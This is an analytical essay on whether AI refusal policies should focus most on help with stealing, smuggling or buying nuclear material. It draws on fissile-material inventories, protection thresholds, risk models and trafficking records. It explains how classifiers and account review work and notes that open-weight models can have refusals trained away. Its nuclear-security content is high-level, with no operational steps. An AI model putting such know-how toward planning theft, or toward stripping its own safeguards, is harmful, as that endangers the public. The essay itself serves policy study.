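# Should AI refusals focus on help with acquiring, stealing or smuggling nuclear material?

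## Nuclear material, the barrier it poses, and how AI models refuse

The companies that build AI models decide which requests their models should refuse, and they usually group nuclear weapons under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). But a nuclear request may concern the physics of a bomb, the guards around a store of plutonium, or the customs rules for a shipment of valves. Which of these should a model be strictest about?

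Whether AI refusals should focus on help with getting nuclear material depends largely on what stops a terrorist group from building a bomb. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress requested, the most significant barrier is getting enough fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), not expertise. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, also describe access to material as the main bottleneck, and think a group might manage a crude device with public information. If this material barrier is as high as these specialists think, a model that helped plan a theft might do more harm than one that explained how a bomb works, though it is debatable whether models should therefore be stricter about refusing the first kind of help.

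Acquisition help is assistance with obtaining nuclear material. Its four kinds are planning a theft, recruiting an insider (a person with authorised access to a facility, its material or its security information), moving material past border detection, and illicitly buying material or controlled goods. Design help is assistance with the physics, engineering or assembly of a nuclear explosive. Ordinary questions can be close to either kind without calling for a refusal, such as an exporter asking whether a pump needs a licence (acquisition) or a student asking why uranium-235 splits more readily than uranium-238 (design). The relevant measure in both cases is uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success above what they could achieve with other available tools.

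### Weapons-usable material and who holds it

Weapons-usable material means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants, most of which now use gas centrifuges, raise that share to at most 5 per cent for the fuel of most power reactors, and usually to more than 90 per cent for weapons. Uranium counts as HEU from 20 per cent, a threshold that is partly a convention. Studies cited in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) found that uranium above 10 per cent could be used in a practical weapon, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check states' nuclear material, has historically kept to 20, as do most regulators.

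Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically.

A terrorist group has no realistic way to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Kristensen and Korda list significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries and reprocessing plants in ten, and such plants can take decades to finish. Japan began building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start operating it in 2027. Rokkasho is a commercial plant, far bigger than a bomb programme needs, but even a small plant requires specialists, controlled equipment and years of undetected work. A group would therefore need material that a state has already made. The National Academies say that getting it would require the state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or the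 failure of the state itself, and known thefts show that controls have failed before.

The standard figures for how much fissile material exists come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives a world total of about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, made up of roughly 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them. Most of the other 140 tonnes is American, and is either reserved as fuel for naval and research reactors or awaiting dilution to a lower enrichment. Countries without nuclear weapons hold about 4 tonnes of HEU.

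By contrast, about 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium are not available for weapons, and most of that came from civilian reprocessing. Britain owns 116.8 tonnes, France 99.5 and Japan 44.4, but plutonium is not always stored in the country that owns it. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that Britain also stores 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium, nearly all of it Japan's. Civilian plutonium is kept mainly at reprocessing plants, at the plants that turn it into reactor fuel, and in the stores beside them.

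Civilian HEU is scarcer, but research reactors have spread it over more countries. *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that 25 countries have got rid of all their weapons-usable material in the past two decades and 24 still have some. The big producers of a common medical isotope used 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year at the turn of the century and now use none. Progress has been slow lately. When Venezuela gave up its last HEU in 2026, it was the first country in eight years to clear out its civilian stock. The shipment, about 13.5 kilograms of uranium according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026), came from a reactor that had been idle since the early 1990s.

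### Two thresholds with different purposes

Discussions of nuclear theft often use two sets of numbers that people easily confuse. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) sorts material into categories and requires the strictest protection for Category I. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

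| Material | Category I | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more, unirradiated | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (a rarer material) | 2 kg or more, unirradiated | 8 kg |
| HEU | 5 kg or more of uranium-235, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 |

Category I determines how closely a state should guard nuclear material. The convention's 1979 text applied its protection levels only to international transport. A 2005 Amendment extended the duty of protection to domestic use, storage and transport, but Nilsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, counted 28 parties to the convention that had still not ratified the amendment.

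Inspectors plan their work at a facility to detect the disappearance of one significant quantity of nuclear material over an accounting period, because the state itself might divert material. The significant quantity allows for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns that it is not a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

A thief with 2 kilograms of plutonium would therefore hold Category I material but only a quarter of a significant quantity. The lower limit is appropriate for guarding material because small thefts can add up. Both amounts are tiny compared with the world's stocks. The 570 tonnes of plutonium is about 71,000 significant quantities, and even the 4 tonnes of HEU in countries without nuclear weapons is about 158.

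### Guards, accounts and borders

Physical protection relies on cameras, sensors and guards to detect an intruder, walls, vaults and locked doors to delay them, and an armed force to respond. It works if the force arrives before the intruder has finished, so detecting the intruder earlier can help as much as delaying them longer. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two principles behind this system. Defence in depth means using several independent layers, so that no single failure opens the way. The graded approach means giving weapons-usable material the heaviest protection. Under the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, for instance, only people vetted for trustworthiness may enter a Category I store, and its guards must be in close contact with a response force. Operators also keep layouts, transport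 schedules and security settings confidential. AI models affect this confidentiality most directly, since they can gather and combine scattered public information far faster than a person can.

In material accounting, an operator records how much nuclear material comes in, how much goes out and how much should be left, then takes a physical inventory and compares it with the records. Staff can count and identify separate items, such as fuel elements. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and every measurement carries some error, so the records and the inventory seldom match exactly. Outside inspectors check these accounts under safeguards run by the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. According to IPFM, those safeguards cover about 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of HEU. Nearly all the rest is checked only by the state that owns it.

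Border controls are meant to catch nuclear material that has already left a site. The National Academies call the detection and recapture of missing material the second line of defence. It consists of radiation detectors at ports and crossings, customs officers, police and intelligence services. Export controls apply to lawful sellers, who must get a licence before shipping nuclear material or equipment on a control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries agree common guidelines, uses the convention's categories of material. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain border and export controls.

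### Crude devices, dirty bombs and state programmes

A crude nuclear device is a simple, unreliable nuclear explosive that a non-state group might try to build. The National Academies expect that it would have a low and unpredictable yield and might go off by accident, but in a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material, often with ordinary explosives, without a nuclear explosion. It would probably close several city blocks, require an expensive clean-up, cause widespread fear and perhaps kill some people.

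Dirty bombs and nuclear weapons require different materials. Dirty bombs use substances such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, which hospitals and industry need and often protect less well, so the National Academies judge a dirty-bomb attack more likely than a nuclear one. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a package of explosive and caesium-137 in a Moscow park, and the authorities dug it up from a few inches below the ground. Caesium-137 cannot fuel a nuclear explosive, so the theft of a hospital's caesium source is weak evidence about how hard it is to get highly enriched uranium. Sabotage of a nuclear plant, which experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum rank beside theft among the gravest outcomes, also requires no weapons-usable material.

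States that want nuclear weapons can build their own plants, so "procurement" for a state programme mostly means buying production equipment and supplies, such as centrifuge parts, special metals, pure graphite and heavy water. Many of these goods have lawful uses, and licensing is a main obstacle to getting them. A terrorist group, which cannot run a production line, would seek the finished material. Nilsson makes a matching distinction between non-proliferation, which tries to keep states from getting nuclear weapons, and nuclear security, which protects material and facilities in peaceful use from criminals and terrorists. A developer's rule against "illicit nuclear procurement" could refer to either kind of procurement, and a filter that can detect a suspicious order for centrifuge parts may not detect a black-market offer of plutonium.

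### How a model comes to refuse

AI safeguards, a developer's measures against misuse of its models, usually start from a written policy. The developer publishes a list of forbidden uses and often keeps more detailed guidance for its staff on what is and isn't allowed.

Developers train a model to follow the policy. After its first training, on an enormous body of text, the model will continue almost any passage a user supplies, dangerous or not. The developer then trains it further on requests paired with good answers, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. People do some of the marking, and other models do some by applying written rules. The model learns a general tendency rather than a list of banned subjects, so it may refuse a harmless question that resembles the bad examples or answer a harmful one that is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

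Many developers add classifiers, automated systems that label conversations as concerning or benign. A classifier typically scores each conversation, and if the score is above a cut-off chosen by the developer, the system blocks the reply or passes the case to a person. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also interrupts more innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are malicious. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one benign conversation in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms. The training examples matter as much as the cut-off. If they all concern bomb design, the classifier may well miss a conversation about guard rotas. The Frontier Model Forum suggests classifiers that flag keywords and the removal of certain information from models as possible defences in the nuclear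 field, but concedes that the value of filtering training data is still an open research question.

When a classifier flags an account, staff or automated tools can review its history, and the developer can then suspend the user or, in a serious case, tell the police. Account review is slow, and the model may have answered long before it happens. But a reviewer can connect requests that look ordinary on their own, which a classifier that checks only one conversation cannot do.

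Classifiers and account review both depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone running a private copy can leave out the classifier, has no account for the developer to review, and can remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of further training.

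## Does a material barrier mean refusing acquisition help first?

The case for being strictest about acquisition help has four premises:

1. A terrorist group needs weapons-usable material and cannot make its own.
2. Getting the material is harder than building a crude device from it.
3. AI models can noticeably raise a group's chance of getting the material.
4. A refusal takes away most of that extra chance, because the group cannot easily find the same help elsewhere.

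Specialists have argued over the first two since the 1970s. The last two concern AI, and facts about uranium or plutonium can't settle them. A developer could accept that material is the main obstacle and still doubt that a chatbot makes theft easier.

### Stealing material is a different problem from making it

Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, agree with the National Academies that a terrorist group would have to get its material from a state. They cite a 1998 US Defense Department estimate that 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the material. Production also took more than 90 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

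That estimate applies to a government that makes its own material. A thief doesn't have to make it, so the cost of an enrichment plant doesn't show how hard theft is. Where security is poor, theft could even be the easier part of getting a bomb. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) wrote that some research reactors had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Many countries have cleared out their material since then. Yet he found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material, which he called something of a puzzle.

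Bunn suggests several explanations. Terrorists may not know which sites hold usable material or how well guarded they are. They may expect an open attack to set off such an intense hunt that they would never finish a bomb. Or they may have felt unready to build one, and so had no reason to steal material yet. If ignorance about sites held groups back, a model that gathers scattered information could help them a good deal. If they felt unready to build a bomb, design help could lead to theft attempts that would not otherwise happen.

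### How hard is it to build a crude device?

Bunn and Wier think many sceptics overrate the difficulty of building a bomb because they compare terrorists with states. Karl-Heinz Kamp, for example, argued in 1998 that a small group could hardly succeed where Iraq had struggled despite vast resources. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions on producing material. A state also wants a safe, reliable weapon that a missile or aircraft can carry, while a terrorist group might settle for one crude, unsafe device.

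They support this with official studies and tests. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that a small group with no access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude device. In the 1960s the US government asked a few physicists just out of graduate school, who knew nothing about weapons, to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a workable design. Decades later, Senator Joe Biden asked the American weapons laboratories whether terrorists could build a bomb. The laboratories then built a device from parts that anyone could buy legally, except for the nuclear material.

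These tests are better evidence about knowledge than about practice. The young physicists only produced a design, and the laboratories employ some of the most experienced weapons specialists in the world. Nobody in either test had to work in hiding with stolen material. Bunn and Wier concede that neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought nuclear weapons, appeared to have put together the capabilities it needed. In an earlier article, *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), they had called building a bomb "a great challenge" even for a group that already had the material. They claim only that nobody could be confident that a sophisticated group with enough material would fail.

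The political scientist John Mueller thinks building a bomb is a formidable obstacle in its own right. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), he quotes Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who judged that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". They argue that builders need precise blueprints, not general ideas, and that the work is dangerous and extremely exacting. Stephen Younger, a former director of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, thought it "farfetched at best" that an isolated group with few tools and unreliable electricity could build one. Mueller adds that the group would have to assemble a skilled and completely loyal team, keep it secret for months or longer, and pay criminals who could raise their price or become informers at any point.

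Mueller counts 20 obstacles from theft to detonation. A group with an even chance at each would succeed less than once in a million attempts, and a group with one chance in three at each would succeed less than once in three billion. These results depend heavily on how he divides up the task, since ten obstacles at even odds would give about one chance in a thousand. He also has to estimate each chance for a group that has already passed every earlier obstacle, and a group able to steal plutonium unnoticed is probably better organised than most. If its chance were 90 per cent at each of the 20, it would succeed about one time in eight.

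Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), takes a position between these. At a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, he agreed that "design is not the hard part", but compared having the instructions to owning car manuals, which do not enable anyone to build a car in a garage. William Potter's review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, lists the practical barriers Levi has in mind, such as getting enough material of the right quality, shaping it and avoiding accidents. Potter reports that most experts think a group could make a crude device from HEU without a state's help, but that they disagree much more about how skilled and large the group would have to be.

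Levi's distinction between design and building matters for AI. If the published literature already covers the basic design, a model that repeats it adds little. A model that could find and correct faults in practical work would help with building, which Levi and Mueller consider hard. A refusal rule limited to blueprints and physics would not cover that help.

The evidence is strong that a group would need to steal or buy nuclear material, but weaker that building a device is much easier than getting the material. No terrorist group is publicly known to have tried to build a device with enough real material, so estimates of how hard it is rest on expert judgement and tests done in comfortable conditions.

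### Three conclusions from one premise

People who agree that material is the main obstacle have drawn quite different lessons from it.

One view is that developers should worry about acquisition help first, and Lackner and Kara come closest to it. They argue that because access to nuclear material is the bottleneck, a key first step is to find out whether models can help a group overcome the security around it. They are writing about how to assess risk rather than what models should refuse. But they do want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters such as a facility's layout, which amounts to refusing one kind of acquisition help.

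Another lesson is that developers should give less attention to nuclear misuse than to biological misuse. The main reason comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which says that biosecurity and cybersecurity do not benefit from the same physical barriers and mature security as the nuclear field. The Forum does not rank the dangers, and it still calls work on nuclear risks essential. But someone dividing a small safety team between the nuclear and biological fields could cite this difference as a reason to assign most of it to biology.

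The remaining conclusion is that money and effort should go into protecting facilities instead of restricting models. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a more appropriate focus than the capabilities of AI. Lackner and Kara also expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear side. Facilities differ widely and operators keep their arrangements secret, so no developer can design safeguards against every route to every site, especially for open-weight models.

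People who agree about the material barrier can still reach these conflicting conclusions because they make different guesses about AI. If models could seriously weaken the barrier and refusals could prevent that, refusing acquisition help first makes sense. If models could hardly weaken it, the barrier would protect cities whatever a chatbot answered, and a developer could reasonably focus on biology instead. If models could weaken it but a determined group would get around any refusal, the sensible response is stronger vaults and better-vetted staff.

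Training AI models to refuse seldom takes money from securing nuclear facilities, because governments and site operators pay for guards, while developers pay for training and filters. The two efforts do compete for the few people who understand both nuclear security and AI.

Several recent statements of the premise also draw on the same conversations and older literature, so there is less independent agreement than the number of papers suggests. The Frontier Model Forum funded the workshops that led to Lackner and Kara's paper, which cites Bunn and Wier for the claim that a group might build a crude device with public information. The Forum's member companies would also benefit if most of the duty fell on nuclear operators, though none of this makes the premise wrong.

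### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how much the size of AI's contribution matters. Suppose a group has a 0.01 chance of acquiring enough material, a 0.5 chance of then building a working device, and a 0.8 chance of then delivering and detonating it. Its total chance of success is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, or one in 250.

| Case | Acquisition | Construction | Delivery | Total | Compared with no AI |
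|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Perfect construction help | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 2 times |
| Large acquisition help | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 5 times |
| Small acquisition help | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0044 | 1.1 times |

Even perfect construction help would only double the group's overall chance of success, because it already had an even chance of building the device. Acquisition has far more room for improvement. Raising the chance of acquisition from 0.01 to 0.05 would multiply the overall chance by five, although the group would still fail to get material 19 times out of 20. But if AI raises the chance of acquisition only to 0.011, the overall chance rises by a tenth, and construction help could easily raise it more.

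One extra percentage point raises the total much more at the least likely step. It doubles the total if added to acquisition but raises it by only 2 per cent if added to construction. The same proportional gain has the same effect at any step, however, so doubling any of the three chances doubles the total. Calling acquisition the bottleneck therefore means that it has the most room for uplift. Developers would have to measure how much of that uplift AI can provide.

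They would also have to know how much of the model's help a refusal removes. Suppose a model raises the chance of acquisition from 0.01 to 0.05 and of construction from 0.5 to 0.8, while the remaining factor stays at 0.8. The overall chance of success is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. If the group could get most of the acquisition help, such as ordinary searching and planning, from another tool, refusing it might remove only a tenth of the gain. Acquisition would fall to 0.046 and the overall chance to about 0.029, a cut of 8 per cent. If construction help is harder to replace and refusing it removes nine-tenths of the gain, construction would fall to 0.53 and the overall chance to about 0.021, a cut of roughly a third. In this case the developer should be stricter about construction help, even though acquisition is the least likely step and the one that AI improved most.

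Bunn's model has the same structure, and he offers its figures as one plausible estimate. He divides acquisition into four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on a black market, and a gift or sale from a state. For each route, he multiplies the chance that a group chooses it by the chance that it works.

He estimates that an attempt has a 0.20 chance of getting the material. Insider theft contributes the most, 0.09, because he gives it a 0.3 chance of being the chosen route and a 0.3 chance of working. Black-market purchase adds 0.06, outsider theft 0.04 and a state's gift or sale 0.01.

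He then assumes a 0.4 chance of turning the material into a working device and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it, which gives each attempt a 0.056 chance of success. If two capable groups each have a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years is 29 per cent.

Acquisition is again the step least likely to succeed, but construction is only twice as likely. Perfect acquisition help would multiply Bunn's total by 5 and perfect construction help by 2.5, compared with 100 and 2 in the invented example. If Mueller is right about construction, it might be as unlikely to succeed as acquisition. If both had a chance of 0.01, perfect help with either would multiply the total by 100, and the material barrier would give a developer no reason to favour refusing one kind of help over the other.

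Bunn's total for one attempt is more than 50,000 times the higher of Mueller's two. In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Jeffrey Lewis noted that Levi and Graham Allison, debating how likely an attack on the United States was, both thought the exact figure unimportant because even a small chance of such a catastrophe is worth worrying about. They are right when the choice is between acquisition and construction refusals, because a refusal that cuts the risk by a third does so whatever the total is. But a developer who wants to rank nuclear misuse against biological misuse needs the total, and the estimates differ too much to provide it.

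Bunn also uses his model to estimate how much better security might help. If upgrades halved the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut the black-market success rate by 40 per cent and reduced the number of attempts by a fifth, the ten-year chance would fall from 29 to 14 per cent. He thinks modest spending could have a large effect because thieves will tend to choose the weakest sites. These inputs are assumed rather than measured, but they show why someone who accepts the material barrier may prefer to spend money on securing facilities. To compare this spending with AI refusals, a developer would need equally explicit figures for premises 3 and 4.

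### Objections to putting acquisition first

The example assumes that help with one step doesn't change the chances of the others. In practice, how much material a group needs depends partly on its skill. Bunn and Wier explain that a group with too little material for the simplest kind of device would have to attempt a more demanding one. Design help could therefore raise the chance of acquiring "enough" by making a smaller theft sufficient. Perfect construction help would then more than double the overall chance.

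However, a device that needs less material is harder to build, so a group that chooses one gives up some of its chance at construction. Design help of this kind raises the group's overall chance of success only if it makes up for that loss, and it does nothing for a group with no material. The objection does show that a developer cannot safely relax its rules on design just because material is scarce, since the scarcer the material, the more a group gains from needing less of it.

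Confidence could matter as well as skill. The number of attempts in Bunn's model depends on how likely a group thinks it is to succeed, so an AI that persuaded a group its design would work might lead it to try. Mueller reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the apparent planner of the September 2001 attacks, said al-Qaeda's bomb efforts never went beyond searching the internet. A patient and encouraging expert could make the next step seem possible to a group that has only read about bombs. Doubling the number of attempts would roughly double the risk, as much as perfect construction help does in the invented example.

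But a group that weighs its prospects sensibly will consider the whole plot. If it sees no way to get material, a design it trusts will not encourage it much, while a convincing theft plan might encourage it more. False confidence could also lead a group to buy material from undercover police. Levi stresses that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, avoid operations they expect to fail, even when their members are willing to die. Developers therefore have a reason to refuse help with both design and acquisition, since either could make a doubtful plot look promising.

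States are a more serious exception, because a government that already has HEU or plutonium, or can produce it, is past the barrier the argument depends on. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may replace some of the scarce expertise that weapons design requires, so that states once deterred by the complexity of a bomb come to see building one as feasible. They also point out that the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories, whereas enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable traces. Design help would thus speed up a state's work at the stage that is hardest for inspectors to detect.

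In the invented example, setting acquisition at 1 raises the total to 0.4. Perfect construction help still only doubles the total, to 0.8, but the increase is now 0.4 instead of 0.004. A refusal may prevent little of that increase, however, because a state has its own engineers and can run an open-weight model in private. Allison and Herzog also acknowledge the opposing view of a researcher named Montgomery, that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes at all. Their own model of the contest between concealment and detection is a way of organising the problem, and they chose its starting values for illustration. They also expect AI to help with producing material, so even for states the concern is not only design. The risk from states is still a good reason to keep strict rules on design help, because what terrorists lack cannot justify relaxing those rules for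 everyone.

Finally, as Levi points out, a plot must succeed at every stage, so defenders need to stop only one. A complete block on construction would prevent an attack just as well as a complete block on theft. Why, then, should it matter which step a developer chooses to block?

It matters because a refusal removes only one source of help, so at best it returns the group to the chance it had without the model, not to zero. In the example, refusing all construction help leaves the chance of successful construction at 0.5, since the group still has books, colleagues and other software. Refusing all acquisition help leaves the chance of successful acquisition at 0.01.

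Levi wants defenders to make failure a little more likely at every stage, starting with security at the source, rather than rely on perfect barriers. Potter describes Levi's comparison with drug smuggling, in which American estimates put the chance of cocaine from South America reaching the United States at 35 to 70 per cent. A drug smuggler with many shipments can tolerate such losses, but someone with a single small stock of uranium might not take the risk. Modest reductions also multiply, so cutting the chances of acquisition, construction and delivery by a fifth each would cut the overall chance of success by nearly half. A developer that can refuse both acquisition and design help with little effect on ordinary users therefore has good reason to do so. It needs to rank them only where its testing, staff time or tolerance for false alarms is limited.

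## What recorded thefts, seizures and security tests show

Bunn judged that an attempt to get nuclear material has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. We can't check this against records, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been. Recorded cases can still show what hindered the known thieves, smugglers and intruders. An AI model that plans well might have helped them if they mainly lacked a good plan, but advice would have helped much less if they lacked access to the material or a buyer they could trust.

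### Many incidents, little weapons-usable material

The largest official record is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states voluntarily report any event in which nuclear or other radioactive material is outside regulatory control. It therefore includes lost hospital sources and contaminated scrap metal as well as smuggled plutonium. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page describes three groups of incidents, sorted by intent. Group I contains confirmed or likely trafficking and malicious use, as well as scams in which somebody offers harmless material as nuclear. Group II contains incidents with too little information to judge, and Group III contains those probably unrelated to trafficking or malicious use.

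States reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), which summarises the agency's latest factsheet. Only 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, fall in Group I. Nuclear Engineering International lists 1,120 in Group II and 3,147 in Group III.

Trafficking in weapons-usable material is far rarer. The IAEA's *Incidents of nuclear and other radioactive material out of regulatory control* (2024) counts 13 Group I incidents with HEU and three with plutonium up to the end of 2023. Those 16 make up less than 5 per cent of the 350 incidents then in Group I, and about 0.4 per cent of the whole database. Nearly half of the Group I incidents involved nuclear material, so most of that material must have been natural uranium or something else that terrorists could not turn into a bomb. According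 to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the 2025 factsheet, none of the three Group I incidents reported for 2024 involved HEU or plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have amounted to grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

Even the small recent rise may not reflect new crimes. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 HEU incidents and two plutonium incidents in Group I as of the end of 2018. Five years later, both counts were one higher, and the matching counts in Group II were one lower. The agency may have moved two old cases from Group II to Group I after learning more about them.

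The yearly totals depend heavily on which countries report and when. A peak in 2006 came from one country's change of practice. The 2025 total of 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, includes a batch of retrospective reports. Group III incidents increased between 2003 and 2005 as countries installed radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. A low total could reflect either few thefts or little effort by states to detect them.

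Group III also contains 20 incidents with HEU, more than the other two groups combined. Some were shipments of scrap metal contaminated with HEU, the latest in 2014. No trafficker seems to have been involved in these shipments, but someone had still lost control of the uranium.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research institute, built a second database from official reports and press coverage. Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* counts 1,558 incidents from 2013 to 2021. Ten of the 352 incidents from 2020 and 2021 involved nuclear material, none of it of the quality or in the quantity needed for a weapon. CNS also compiled the data for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report for 2017, which records the loss of 1.4 grams of HEU. CNS stopped updating the database in February 2023.

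Meyer thinks the CNS total is a massive undercount, since only six countries routinely publish their incidents. Russia, which owns more HEU than any other country, is not one of them. Documents from a Russian consumer health agency mention 209 cases of lost control over radiation sources and similar events in 2018 and 192 in 2019, while CNS had found only 50 Russian incidents since 2013. The Russian figures include events that CNS would not count, such as a raised radiation reading from a traveller at a border, but the gap is wide.

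Nearly 70 per cent of the thefts that states reported over the past decade took place during authorised transport. Most stolen items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine rather than plutonium, and they often travel in ordinary vehicles. In Florida in 2021, for example, someone stole a soil-testing gauge while a technician stopped for coffee. If such thefts are relevant to terrorism at all, it is because the sources could be used in dirty bombs, but many of the thieves probably wanted the device or its scrap value.

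### Sellers without buyers

Seven public cases of attempted smuggling or sale give a better idea of what the people involved could and couldn't do.

| Case | Material | Insider | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | 1.5 kg of HEU | Yes, an engineer | Arrest over other thefts |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg of HEU | Probably, at a Russian institute | Anonymous tip |
| Georgia, 2003 | About 170 g of HEU | Unknown | Arrest at the border |
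| Georgia, 2006 | About 80 g of HEU | Unknown | Undercover buyer |
| Georgia, 2010 | 18 g of HEU | Unknown | Undercover buyer |
| Moldova, 2011 | A few grams of HEU | Unknown | Undercover buyer |
| Ebisawa, United States, guilty plea 2025 | Samples with uranium, thorium and plutonium | None known | Undercover agent |

The uranium in the first six cases totals about 4.5 kilograms, including roughly 4 kilograms of uranium-235. A terrorist group that had bought all of it would have had only about a sixth of a significant quantity, and less than the Category I threshold.

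The Podolsk thief was a chemical engineer and long-time employee of Luch, a research institute outside Moscow. He took small amounts of HEU over five months. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, he had no particular buyer in mind and was trying to find out whether a market existed. Police arrested him on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then discovered the uranium. A Russian court gave him three years' probation. He didn't need a model's help to reach the material, but he did need a buyer, and perhaps advice on whether any existed.

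In December 1994, Czech police found a larger amount of uranium in a parked car in Prague and arrested a Czech nuclear physicist and two men from the former Soviet Union. Investigators later linked the uranium to a nuclear institute in Russia. German police had recovered just under a gram of what seems to be the same material in an operation that June, so somebody had probably been trying to find a buyer for at least six months.

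In four of the other five cases, the would-be buyer was working for the police. Oleg Khintsagov, the Russian trader whom Georgian officers arrested in 2006, claimed that he could get another two or three kilograms. No such stock was ever found, and sellers of contraband exaggerate. His claim may still have had some basis, because the IAEA notes that circumstantial information in some cases suggested the material was a sample from a larger unsecured stockpile.

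Takeshi Ebisawa was better connected than most of these sellers. American prosecutors describe him as a leader in Japanese organised crime who also dealt in drugs and weapons. He offered nuclear material from Myanmar to an undercover agent, believing that it would go to an Iranian general. Despite his years of criminal experience, he did not realise that the buyer was an agent. An American laboratory found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in the samples. In January 2025 he pleaded guilty to trafficking nuclear material, among other charges.

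A model could suggest where these sellers might look for a buyer or help them write an offer, but it cannot vouch for a stranger, and a seller who advertises more widely is also easier for the police to find. A terrorist group looking for material faces the same uncertainty, since the seller may be a swindler or an undercover agent. Scams and attempted scams make up almost 13 per cent of Group I. A model might help a buyer recognise the crudest of them, which would be real uplift, but the buyer would still have to find someone with genuine material.

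The argument for more substantial uplift is that AI could help with planning. According to the factsheet quoted in Physics Today, most trafficking incidents show "ad hoc planning and a lack of resources and technical proficiency". People like that have the most to gain from a competent adviser who is available at any hour. Some of them might have avoided arrest with better advice, and a group that could repeat small purchases without getting caught would be much more dangerous than any single seller in the table. But nearly all of the sellers had only grams, so better planning would just have helped them sell small amounts, unless those grams really were samples from a larger stock.

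The IAEA now describes the few professional cases differently. In its 2024 factsheet, it wrote that none of the better-organised cases had occurred for almost a decade. According to Physics Today, the 2026 factsheet refers to a few such cases in the past decade, committed by people with a record of trafficking or other crime. States may have reported new cases, or the agency may have reassessed old ones.

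Police stings make all this evidence hard to interpret. An undercover officer who offers a large sum can create a sale that would not otherwise have happened. German police seized about 360 grams of plutonium at Munich airport in August 1994 after such an offer, and a parliamentary inquiry spent years examining whether Germany's intelligence service had encouraged the smuggling. In 2019 the IAEA took attempted sales as a sign of "perceived demand". By 2024 it had replaced that remark with a note that sting operations often detect these attempts.

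Stings also catch careless sellers more easily than careful ones. If a few competent traffickers have sold HEU to a real customer, their cases are missing from the table, and the sellers it lists look more amateurish than traffickers as a whole. The IAEA says nobody knows how many sales have succeeded. The record is therefore good evidence that many sellers fail because they find no genuine buyer, but not that all of them do.

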